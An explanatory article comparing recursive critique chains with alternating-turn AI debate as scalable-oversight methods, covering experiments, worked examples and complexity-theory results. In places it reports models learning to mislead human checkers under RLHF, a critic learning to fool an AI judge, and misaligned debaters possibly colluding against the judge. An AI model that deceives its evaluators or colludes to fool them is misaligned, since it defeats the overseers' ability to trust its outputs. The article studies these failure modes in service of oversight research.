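# Recursive critique chains compared with alternating-turn AI debate

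## What are critique chains and AI debates?

Critique chains and AI debates are two ways to help a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, evaluate the work of a stronger model. In a critique chain, a model criticises an answer, a model then criticises that criticism, and so on, until the judge rules on the last criticism. In a debate, two models with opposed goals take turns arguing, and the judge picks the winner. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

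### Why the judge needs help

Developers train language models largely on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The training therefore rewards approval, which indicates correctness only to the extent that raters can tell right from wrong. When they can't, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. This can happen on ordinary tasks, such as finding every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, two examples given in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

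Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with RLHF to answer questions about a long passage and to write Python programs. They then asked people to check the outputs within three minutes per question or ten per program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. For the programming task, the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because checkers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A model trained that way will predictably learn to write programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. The reading result doesn't have this problem, because its reward models learned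 from real human judgments.

Critique chains and debate both rest on the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume this holds for many tasks, though not all, where "easier" can mean requiring less labour or fewer insights. If the output is only a yes or no, checking it can be as hard as answering the question from scratch, so they suggest also requiring an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

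A critique is a statement that evaluates an answer, usually by naming a flaw in it. Critiques are useful because they show the judge where to look. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) observe in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that verifying a bug someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. But critiques can also be wrong, and some are hard to judge. As Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote in *AI safety via debate*, "flaws of flaws can have flaws." Someone therefore has to evaluate the critique, and perhaps that evaluation too. Critique chains and debate differ in who does this and what they gain from it.

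### How a critique chain runs

In its simplest form, a critique chain starts with a question and a model's answer. A critic reads both and writes a critique. Another critic reads the question, the answer and the critique, then writes a second-order critique (C2) that evaluates whether the first one holds up. A third-order critique (C3) evaluates the C2. The designer fixes the number of levels beforehand, and the judge rules on the last critique. One model can write every level, or different models can. Earlier participants cannot reply, so if the C2 misreads the first critique, the critic who wrote it has no chance to object.

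Saunders and colleagues trained models on the bottom levels of such a chain. In the critique task, the model reads a question and an answer and describes a flaw in the answer. In the "helpfulness" task, it also reads the critique and judges, yes or no, whether the critique is valid and useful. The models learned both tasks by imitating human examples, so they were not trained to win against another speaker. The critic had to produce a critique even for a perfect answer, but users could decide whether to ask for one by checking a separate yes-or-no score for whether the answer contained any flaw.

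The fullest version comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, a different team from the one that studied RLHF. Their chain works in pairs. Two responses to the question stand at the base, each with its full reasoning. A first-order critic compares them and writes a rationale and an answer of its own. In the paper's notation, with Q for the question, R for a response, T for a rationale and A for an answer, that step is

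C¹(Q, R₁, R₂) → (T¹, A¹).

The second-order critic receives all of that material plus two such critiques:

C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C¹₁, C¹₂) → (T², A²).

Each further order adds two more critiques. Every level ends in a new answer to the original question, whereas the helpfulness task would give only a verdict on the level below. The judge's ruling is also a critique, so when a person ruled on a pair of AI-written critiques, the experimenters counted the ruling as a C2.

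The written instructions let a critic side with one of the two texts, agree with both, or reject both and argue for something else. They prioritized clear reasoning over accuracy and gave nobody a side to win for. Such an exchange is one-sided in the sense that no speaker is rewarded for defeating another, so it remains one-sided even when two critics flatly disagree.

### How a debate runs

Irving and colleagues set out the original game in five steps:

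1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may coincide.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge's task can be as simple as naming the agent who said the most useful true thing. Because the agents take turns, each can answer the other's last statement. A rebuttal is a reply that disputes the specific claim the previous speaker made.

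The exchange ends at the turn limit, or earlier if an agent resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end just because the judge feels ready to decide.

Debate is mainly a training method. Two copies of one model debate, the judge's verdict supplies the reward, and over many rounds the model should learn to give answers that hold up under criticism. Once it has, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting. The method also depends on how well the opponent argues. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side was raising all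 the relevant criticisms.

Few experiments follow the five steps exactly. The human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues wrote their opening statements simultaneously and took turns afterwards. The judge also spoke, gave a probability for each answer every round, and chose when to stop, with 0.05 points deducted for each extra round. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters always wrote simultaneously, for a fixed number of rounds, so they could not rebut an argument until the next round. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer-critic format, in which one model proposes an answer and argues for it, and the other decides whether to agree or disagree. It also includes a version without rebuttals, in which the judge sees only the answer and the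 critic's opening position. The literature uses "debate" for all of these formats as well as for the strict alternating-turn version.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline in which a single advocate argues to the judge without an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it similarly, as one model arguing for an answer and responding to a weaker judge's questions. In the original version, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to represent a worst case of RLHF in which an expert actively argues for falsehoods. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would never endorse makes the baseline artificially weak. They instead use "open" consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it actually produced. The significance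 of debate outperforming consultancy therefore depends on which version was used.

### One function in both protocols

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

It works on ordinary lists. On an empty list it divides by zero and crashes.

If a critique chain stops at the answer, the judge has to decide whether the function is right with no hint of where to look. She tries it on 2 and 4, gets 3 and approves it, much as the time-pressed checkers did with their two or three simple tests.

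Suppose a critic then adds that the function crashes on an empty list. The judge can confirm this in seconds by running the function on one. She still has to decide whether the crash matters, since the request never mentioned empty lists, and her verdict on the function depends on that decision.

A possible C2 on that question is that the function does crash on an empty list, but callers never pass one, so there is no real flaw. If the exchange stops here, the judge must decide whether the claim about callers is true. If she accepts the C2, the critique fails and the function stands as far as this flaw goes. If she rejects it, the critique stands and the function needs a fix. When the program calls the function in only two places, she can check the claim by reading both. But she can't see the callers if the function is in a public library. The C2 is then harder to check than the critique,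 because one run confirmed the crash, while the C2 is a claim about every caller. The idea that each level is easier to check than the one below it is a hypothesis, and this example is a small reason not to take it for granted.

In a debate, the same sentences can appear in the same order. Alice proposes the function and Bob opposes it without offering a rival function, as in the proposer-critic format. Bob says that the function crashes on an empty list. If the debate stops there, the judge again runs one test and weighs whether the crash matters, but Alice has had no chance to reply. If the debate continues, Alice replies that callers never pass an empty list. If it stops after her reply, the judge must name a winner and should notice that Alice gains from making this claim whether or not it is true. The writer of a C2 had no such incentive and could have written "correct, and serious"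 without penalty.

If Bob gets another turn, his incentive starts to help the judge, because wanting to win gives him a reason to search the function's callers. He might find a page that calls the function to show a product's average rating before anybody has rated the product. If he names that page, the judge has only one piece of code to read, and Bob wins unless Alice can show that the page checks for an empty list first. If he searches and finds nothing, his silence counts in Alice's favour, but only to the extent that the judge trusts that he looked. A C3 could name the same page, but its writer has been instructed to evaluate the C2 and has no stake in the outcome.

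The example also shows why Irving and colleagues don't let the judge stop the debate as soon as she feels sure. She might have rejected the function after Bob's first statement, accepted it after Alice's reply and rejected it again after Bob's second statement. A judge could also change her mind in their own example, which is about whether to go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. Bali seems better until one agent points out that the passport won't arrive in time, but the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

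### Where the two methods came from

Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate first, in 2018, but they tried it only on a toy image task and left debates in ordinary language to later work. The same year, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents that people have already trained help them evaluate the next, more capable agent. This is an ancestor of the critique chain because the helper assists evaluation and doesn't compete against an opponent. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, fine-tuned models on human-written critiques of summaries, and the models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Michael and colleagues added the consultancy baseline in 2023. In 2025, Wen and colleagues extended critique to critiques of critiques, with human and AI critics working on exam questions at levels as high as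 C3. They consider their method closer to debate than to schemes that split a task into subtasks, since it follows a single line of argument to greater depth. They say it differs from debate because the game isn't zero-sum and the judge may reject both sides.

The table sets the basic forms side by side.

| | Critique chain | Alternating-turn debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Author of the answer, then one or two critics per level | Two agents with opposed goals | One consultant, with questions from the judge |
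| What a speaker sees | The question and every level below | The question, both answers and all earlier statements | The question, its own answer and the dialogue so far |
| What a speaker gains by | Nothing tied to another speaker's defeat | Winning the verdict at the opponent's expense | Persuading the judge |
| Chance to rebut | None for authors of lower levels | Every turn | No opponent to rebut |
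| When it stops | At a level fixed beforehand | At the turn limit, or when an agent resigns | After a fixed number of rounds, or when the judge ends it |
| What the judge decides | Whether the top critique is right, and so whether the answer stands | Which agent won | Whether to accept the consultant's answer |

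## When does a chain of critiques amount to a debate?

A critique chain has the same transcript as a debate whenever each level contests the level directly below it. The exchange about the averaging function, for example, had the same sentences in both protocols up to Alice's reply about the callers. But a judge also needs to know how the speakers came to write those sentences. An answer that survives a critic trying hard to defeat it has passed a tougher test than one that survives a routine comment, even if the transcripts are identical.

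### Matching levels to turns

The answer is level 0, and the level 1 critique attacks it. A level 2 critique (C2) that contests the first critique defends the answer, and a level 3 critique (C3) that contests the C2 attacks the answer again. If each critique contests the one before it, the chain corresponds to a debate in which Alice gives and defends the answer at even levels and Bob attacks it at odd levels.

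| Level | Statement | Effect on the answer | Speaker in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, answer | Here is a function that averages a list | Proposes it | Alice |
| 1, critique | It crashes on an empty list | Attacks it | Bob |
| 2, C2 | Callers never pass an empty list | Defends it | Alice |
| 3, C3 | The product page does, before the first rating | Attacks it | Bob |

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on training models with verdicts from an AI judge, includes transcripts with the same structure as a critique chain. Alice solves a problem (the answer), Bob criticises her solution (the critique), Alice rebuts his criticism (the critique of the critique, or C2), and the judge rules.

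The pattern holds only if every level contests the one below. If each level is assigned −1 for contesting the level below and +1 for endorsing it, the product of these values shows whether the top level attacks the answer (−1) or defends it (+1). Three levels that all contest give (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1, so the top level attacks the answer. But if the C2 endorses the critique and the C3 contests the C2, the product is (−1)(+1)(−1) = +1, and the C3 defends the answer. A judge who rules on the top level therefore has to know which levels contested and which endorsed before she can infer anything about the answer from her ruling.

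A critic can also break the pattern by changing the subject. Suppose the C3 ignores the claim about callers and reports that the function fails on a list containing text. That may be true and useful, but it is a new critique of the answer and leaves the C2 uncontested. In debate, Irving and colleagues treat such a move as an admission of defeat. If Alice recommends Alaska, Bob recommends Bali and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. They concede that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other. Their rule is meant for debaters at the end of training, who would have opened with Hawaii if it were the best answer. A critique chain has no equivalent rule, so a designer who wants it to produce a debate has to instruct each critic to address the critique it is responding to.

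### What a matching transcript leaves out

Irving and colleagues developed the idea of debate from critique chains, describing a debate "between competing agents" as the natural limit of criticising criticisms. To compete, an agent needs an opponent, a reward for winning, and the freedom to look for the best reply. A critique chain can read like a debate without any of these.

The two roles need opposed goals, but the same model can play both. Debaters are usually two copies of one model, and Saunders and colleagues likewise trained one model to answer and to criticise, so that the critic would know about any mistake the answerer knew about. If one model writes every level of a chain with no stake in any of them, it can carry the same misunderstanding from the answer into the critique and on into the C2. Naming two debaters in the transcript doesn't guarantee that they oppose each other.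 In a post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton say that even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are trying as hard as they can to win. Models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

How a critic is rewarded affects what the judge can infer from an objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can against Alice's solution, whether or not it is correct. Bob may even lie, and they would still count the protocol as working, because they keep only Alice's first response at deployment. Since Bob always attacks, the judge can learn only from the content of his attack. When a critic is free to endorse the answer, the decision to object is itself some evidence of a flaw. The two protocols can therefore produce the same text when the answer is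 wrong but different texts when it is right, because the critic in the chain can write "no problem found" while Bob has to invent an objection.

Two AIs can take turns without being rivals. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares two protocols in which a pair of AI advisers start from different answers and read each other's arguments. In the version it calls debate, each must defend its initial answer to the end. In the collaborative version, both aim to find the correct answer. After each exchange they look for a crux, meaning a disputed premise, inference or subquestion behind their disagreement. Each then updates its confidence in the two answers and either keeps its own or adopts the other's. These advisers genuinely disagree and reply to each other repeatedly, but neither gains from beating the other.

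Much of the argument for debate depends on each side being free to choose its best reply, which is the easiest condition to overlook. The full reason for an answer is a tree of points, objections and replies that is far too big to show a judge. Irving and colleagues say that a single path through the tree is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose each step. They compare this to the board game Go. An amateur who watches one game between two professionals can reasonably guess that the winner is the better player, although she couldn't evaluate their moves herself. If the players had instead picked each move at random from a list of plausible ones, she could infer much less from the result.

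A critique chain that draws one sample per level is closer to the random game. Suppose a wrong answer has a single fatal flaw, and any one draft from the critic mentions it 30% of the time. A chain with one sampled critique then misses the flaw 70% of the time. A critic that writes eight independent drafts and reliably submits the strongest misses it only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of the time. If the judge sees a weak objection from the eight-draft critic fail, she has some reason to think that there was no better one. She has very little reason to think so when the critic drew only one sample, because it may have been a bad one. Likewise, a right answer can fall because the C2 defending it happens to be a poor sample.

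It isn't clear how much the choice of reply helps in practice. Best-of-N sampling, which means drawing several arguments and submitting the best, is a simpler substitute for training debaters to argue better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no improvement from it, which the paper calls a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. Adding more turns didn't help either. Both results come from models that had not been trained to debate, and the paper suggests that trained debaters might learn to use the extra rounds to answer their opponent's last claim.

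### A broad and a narrow use of "debate"

Under a broad enough definition of debate, every critique chain is one. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, told Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that debate in its most general sense is just "the idea of having models that are critiquing themselves". He was fairly confident that models would critique themselves, but less confident about details such as how to structure the exchange or which other schemes to combine it with.

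But when Filan asked whether a debater who understood the judge too well might manipulate her, Irving's answer relied on the narrower sense. He wanted the protocol to be safe because the game is played well and its equilibrium is honest behaviour, not because the debaters have a poor model of the human. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy, so this argument requires players who are trying to do well at something. A critique chain without rewards belongs to the family Irving described, but this reason to trust the result doesn't apply to it.

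Wen and colleagues draw the line more narrowly. They are right that their chain isn't zero-sum, but the reason is that nobody in it scores any points, not that the judge is free to reject both sides. "Zero-sum" describes what the speakers gain and lose. A judge who rejected both debaters could give each of them half a point, and one debater's gain would still be the other's loss. The judge's freedom matters when two rival answers are both wrong, because a judge who has to name a winner may endorse an error. Proposer-critic debate also avoids this problem, since Bob can show that Alice is wrong without offering an answer of his own.

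Critique chains in general resemble debate in that both follow a single line of argument, as the paper notes, but the paper's own chains fit this description only loosely. The two authors at each level don't reply to each other, and the next critic compares their texts and gives its own answer, which doesn't have to attack either one.

A worked example in their annotation guide shows how far this is from attack and defence. The question is which option does not reflect the value of passing on traditional crafts, according to a Chinese text. One response picks A, about farm tools. The other picks B, because the text mentions kitchen pottery while the option mentions medical pottery. Both critics side with B. The guide gives a model C2 that agrees with both critics about B, adds that one of them argued poorly against A, and settles on B because it is clearly right. By the parity rule, this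 C2 should defend the original answer against its critics, but it endorses them. There also isn't a single original answer to defend, since the chain began with two rival answers.

To become a debate, this design would have to start from a single response, use one critic per level and require each critic to contest the text one level down. Critics could then no longer agree, as the C2 in the example did in saying that a conclusion was right but part of the reasoning was weak. The rising accuracy that Wen and colleagues report for human critics at higher levels is therefore stronger evidence about comparing parallel reviews than about exchanges in which each speaker tries to refute the previous one.

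### A two-step debate in 2022

Saunders and colleagues came closer to an exact match between critique and debate with a design that used only an answer, one critique and a verdict. Their main experiment used a different design, and the two results support different conclusions.

In the main experiment, labelers (contractors OpenAI pays to write and rate text) looked for flaws in short summaries, each covering one topic in a longer passage. Some worked alone. Others also saw eight critiques, written by a model and sorted by its estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. A third of the summaries came from the model, a third from people doing their honest best, and a third from people who had planted a hard-to-spot flaw. Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. They found something to criticise in the model's summaries 78% of the time and rated them 4.9 out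 of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 for labelers working alone.

A higher count of flaws could also mean that labelers accepted bad critiques. To check this, the team asked the people who had planted flaws whether anybody had found them. Assisted labelers found the planted flaws 45% of the time and unassisted labelers 27%. The people who planted the flaws also judged about the same share of critiques valid with assistance (71%) as without it (73%), so the extra critiques were no worse on average. This is good evidence that critiques help people notice flaws. In this setting, though, the labelers were free to use, edit or ignore what the model wrote, and they rated the summary themselves.

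The "2-step debate" in the paper's appendix removes that freedom. A model gives an answer, a model critiques it, and the judge evaluates only the critique. The answer counts as good if and only if the critique is unhelpful. This matches the parity rule exactly, because a successful attack at level 1 defeats the answer. The verdicts also provide a reward, so an answerer trained on them would learn to give answers that receive no valid critique.

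Saunders and colleagues took pairs of human-written summaries, one honest and one misleading, and compared two signals for picking out the honest one. They trained no debaters and used no human judges for this test. The first signal was a direct classifier, the model's estimated probability that a summary contained any flaw. For the second, the model wrote several critiques of each summary and the experimenters took the highest helpfulness score, which gave the critic some freedom to choose its best attack. The critique-based signal improved with more critiques, but it never separated honest from misleading summaries as well as the direct classifier did, and it seemed to be levelling off below that mark. They concluded that a naive two-step debate would probably do worse on this task than ordinary training on human judgments.

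The paper gives several reasons not to treat this result as conclusive about debate. One is that the helpfulness score may have favoured nit-picking over serious criticism, so a model trained to predict severity could have done better. Two samples in the paper make this plausible. For a summary about human rights policy, all five critiques concerned the spelling of "principals", and one of them scored 0.73 out of 1. For a summary about the coronavirus, a critique that called the last sentence irrelevant scored 0.89, while one that pointed out a claim the article never made scored 0.78. If an answer is judged by whether its top-scoring critique is helpful, a misspelling can count against it as much as a false claim.

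The result may also depend on the task. Labelers could evaluate the summaries in about ten minutes, so their mistakes may have been mostly random carelessness, which a classifier can average out with enough data. Debate should be more useful where people's direct judgments are consistently wrong in the same direction, because more data doesn't correct a shared bias. Saunders and colleagues also expected that larger models might change the result.

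The classifier may also have won because it can use anything that correlates with flaws, including cues the model can't put into words, while a critic has to name a flaw that somebody else can recognise. In the paper's related tests on summaries, the models were better at telling good answers from bad than at explaining what was wrong, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The same limit applies to debate, where detecting a flaw doesn't help Bob win if he can't explain it.

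The paper also compared ways of presenting critiques to people. The best of eight critiques was more useful than one drawn at random, and seeing all eight was more useful still. This helps explain why assistance worked in the main experiment when the two-step debate did not. A labeler with eight critiques can ignore a complaint about spelling and use the others, whereas the outcome of the two-step debate depends on a single critique.

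DeepMind has since trained the roles that Saunders and colleagues only simulated. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe using an AI judge's verdicts to reward Alice for solutions to competition maths problems and Bob for successful criticism. They report that Alice became more accurate than a model trained on the judge's verdicts without an opponent. A chain of this shape can therefore give a useful training signal once it has the missing conditions. However, the training needed a limit on the length of Bob's visible critiques. In preliminary runs without one, he learned to fool the judge and accuracy collapsed.

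### Who speaks last

The number of levels also determines which side has the final word, because odd levels are attacks and even levels are defences. Adding a level can change the judge's verdicts without making them more accurate.

Suppose a judge examines 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. After one critique, she rejects 80 of the wrong answers and accepts 60 of the right ones. After a rebuttal she is more lenient, and after a second attack she is stricter again.

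| The judge has read up to | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critique | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| The rebuttal | 55 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| The second attack | 75 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 155 of 200 | 77.5% |

After the rebuttal, the judge accepts 25 right answers that she had rejected because of the critique, but also 25 wrong ones. She could have achieved the same result without a rebuttal by being more lenient with every answer. The second attack, by contrast, leads her to reject 20 wrong answers but only 5 right ones. Something in it, perhaps a specific page of code that she could check, helped her tell right answers from wrong ones.

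The 70% figures are equal only because half the answers were right. Accuracy is p × a + (1 − p) × r, where p is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers the judge accepts and r is the share of wrong answers she rejects. If 90% of the answers are right, she scores 62% after the critique, 82% after the rebuttal and 79.5% after the second attack. If only 10% are right, she scores 78%, 58% and 75.5%. An experiment that reports only accuracy could make the rebuttal look very helpful or very harmful, depending on the mix of questions. Reporting both error rates avoids this, as does considering how much each error matters. A developer about to deploy the code may care far more about wrong answers accepted than about right ones sent back for another look.

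Real judges don't always favour the last speaker. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when AI debaters spoke in sequence, the second had an advantage. Brown-Cohen and Kenton saw something similar in training, where Bob could tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while Alice had to write a solution that would survive any critique he might make. They regard part of this advantage as desirable, because it forces Alice to produce very convincing solutions. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant difference between alternating and simultaneous debates, even though the second speaker in the alternating version could answer the other's final argument without facing a reply.

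Two studies from October 2026 found an advantage for the side that came first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. These scores are close to the 63% and 37% that a judge would get by ignoring the arguments and choosing the first speaker 63% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) presented the same debates to AI judges in both orders. Google's Gemma was 77.0% accurate before the debate. Its accuracy rose to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29.3% when it came second. Qwen and Llama showed a smaller effect, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed none. The debaters in that study wrote simultaneously, so neither had an unanswered last word, and the result reflects the order in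 which the judges read the arguments.

Such large effects are a warning sign in theory as well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a mathematical model of debate in which the final speaker can make bolder claims because no reply will follow. If the judge's final estimates under the two speaking orders differ by δ when both sides play optimally, at least one of those estimates is off by δ/2 or more. For example, if she ends at 40 with one order and at 60 with the other, at least one estimate is off by 10 or more, wherever the truth lies. The paper concludes that if reversing the order matters much, the debate is probably far from promoting truth.

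This is easy to test in a debate between rival answers, because either side can go first. In a critique chain, the critique can't come before the answer, but the designer can take answers whose correctness is known and show one group of judges the whole chain and another group everything except the top level. If the extra level changes the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same amount, as the rebuttal did in the invented example, it has only made the judges more or less lenient. Elasky and colleagues ran a comparable test on proposer-critic debates about code and logic. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

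## What does each further round add in complexity theory?

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect more from later rounds than Elasky and colleagues found, at least when the speakers are perfect. This branch of computer science sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Researchers can apply it to debate by working out which questions a weak judge can settle after hearing one statement, two statements or many.

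Irving and colleagues built the analogy by replacing the human judge with a program, H, that reads the question and the speakers' statements and then accepts or rejects. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as a rough definition of "efficient". A program that tries every setting of n switches doesn't qualify, because there are 2ⁿ settings, which is more than a quintillion for sixty switches. The speakers have unlimited computing power and always make the best available move.

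### From a checkable answer to one that survives every critique

Without help, the judge can settle only the questions she can solve herself. Theorists call this class P. If a speaker can show her something first, she can also settle questions whose "yes" answers come with an argument she can check. Solving a very large sudoku may be beyond her, but she can easily check a completed grid. This larger class is NP. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes when

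∃x H(q, x) = 1,

which reads "there exists an x that makes H accept". Saunders and colleagues place ordinary RLHF at this level, because people only have to recognise a good output. Having people rewrite the model's answers may gain nothing over P, since people must then supply the improvements themselves.

A critique adds a second kind of move. Alice gives an answer x, Bob looks for a critique y that will make the judge reject it, and Alice can win only if

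∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or "there exists an x such that, for every y, H accepts". Questions of this form make up Σ₂P, the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy (NP is the first). As Saunders and colleagues put it, the standard problem at this level asks whether there is an answer with no recognisable critique. The judge only has to recognise a good critique when she sees one.

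For example, Alice must choose x, either 0 (false) or 1 (true), so that "(x or y) and (x or not y)" is true whichever value Bob chooses for y.

| Alice's x | Bob's y | x or y | x or not y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | true | true | accept |
| 1 | 1 | true | true | accept |
| 0 | 0 | false | true | reject |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | reject |

The answer x = 1 survives every critique, but Bob can refute x = 0 by playing y = 0, which makes "x or y" false. The judge only puts the two chosen values into the formula and reads off the result. She wouldn't need to search even if Bob had a quintillion critiques to choose from.

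Her verdict can be wrong if Bob chooses badly, though. If the formula were just "x or y", the only critique that refutes x = 0 would be y = 0. If Bob played y = 1 instead, she would accept a bad answer.

A C2 lets Alice reply to whichever critique Bob chose, and the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) = 1. Saunders and colleagues describe this level, Σ₃P, as training a model to critique critiques and asking people to evaluate the result. Each further switch between Alice and Bob moves the exchange up one level.

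| What the judge reads, besides the question | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H | P |
| Answer | ∃ H | NP |
| Answer and critique | ∃∀ H | Σ₂P |
| Answer, critique and C2 | ∃∀∃ H | Σ₃P |
| Answer, critique, C2 and C3 | ∃∀∃∀ H | Σ₄P |
| A number of turns that grows with the question | ∃∀∃∀… H | PSPACE |

The order of moves matters even with a perfect judge. Suppose Alice picks a bit x, Bob picks a bit y, and the judge accepts when exactly one of them is 1. If Alice goes first, Bob copies her and wins. If Bob goes first, Alice picks the opposite value and wins. The judge makes no mistake in either game, because the first tests whether some x works against every y, while the second tests whether every y has some x that works against it. A designer therefore has to choose a speaking order that matches the question.

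### How debate reaches PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow with the size of the question. Their proof is short because theorists already knew that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a long formula that alternates between "there exists" and "for every". Alice and Bob take turns filling in the values, and H evaluates the completed formula. If both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when the true answer is yes.

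In their example of counting prime numbers, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob disputes this, so Alice must split her total between the two halves. She says there are four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges the second half. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. She then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and he challenges 14–15. Finally she has to say that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

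At each step, the judge only had to check that Alice's two subtotals added up to the total in dispute. If Alice's total is wrong and her subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong, so Bob always has something to challenge. If she had told the truth at the start, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won. Sixteen numbers need four splits, and a billion need about thirty. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a long simulation: Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

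The example also shows that a fixed number of rounds can't settle questions of every size. If Alice listed a thousand subtotals at a time, three rounds would cover a billion numbers. But if the question concerned numbers up to 100 digits long, three rounds would still leave her and Bob arguing over about 10⁹¹ numbers. Complexity classes describe what happens as questions grow without limit, so a short chain can still be good enough for every question people ask in practice.

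### What opposed goals add to a critique chain

Two consecutive moves by speakers with the same goal count as one move. If Alice writes x and an ally then adds y in support, the formula is ∃x ∃y H(q, x, y). Alice could have written x and y together in one longer message, so the exchange is still in NP. Two critics in a row who both want the answer to fail also count as one move. In this model, a chain's power depends on how often the side changes, so adding a level with the same goal as the previous one doesn't increase it.

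In the game where exactly one of x and y must be 1, the judge loses information if both speakers want her to accept. Alice plays 1, her ally plays 0, and they win every time. The judge learns that an acceptable pair exists, but not whether Alice's x could withstand an opponent.

As an exception, a judge who tosses coins and asks questions the speaker can't predict can settle every PSPACE problem by interrogating one speaker. This result is called IP = PSPACE. But the known proof rewrites the judge's program as algebra, which nobody can do with a human judge's opinion. The result generally fails when the judge's opinion is a black box.

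A neutral critic, like those in the chains Wen and colleagues built, matches neither the "there exists" nor the "for every" quantifier, so these theorems don't apply to it. It might still help a judge by supplying facts or catching mistakes.

Still, a critic can have an opposed goal outside debate. If the designers of a recursive reward modeling system reward the helper model for flaws that people accept as valid, the helper succeeds when the answer fails. Saunders and colleagues therefore put n steps of recursive reward modeling at the same level as n steps of debate. When the number of steps isn't fixed, the two can fall in different complexity classes. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post that sorts oversight proposals by complexity class, puts recursive reward modeling at EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, and debate at PSPACE, a class contained in EXP. Helpers that call on further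 helpers can recurse to exponential depth, which is impossible in a debate transcript of reasonable length.

A critique chain that ends at C3 is limited to Σ₄P, even if every critic is perfect and opposes the one before. A four-statement debate has the same limit. In this model, a long debate has an advantage over a short critique chain because its number of turns can grow with the size of the question. A chain with opposed critics could also grow this way.

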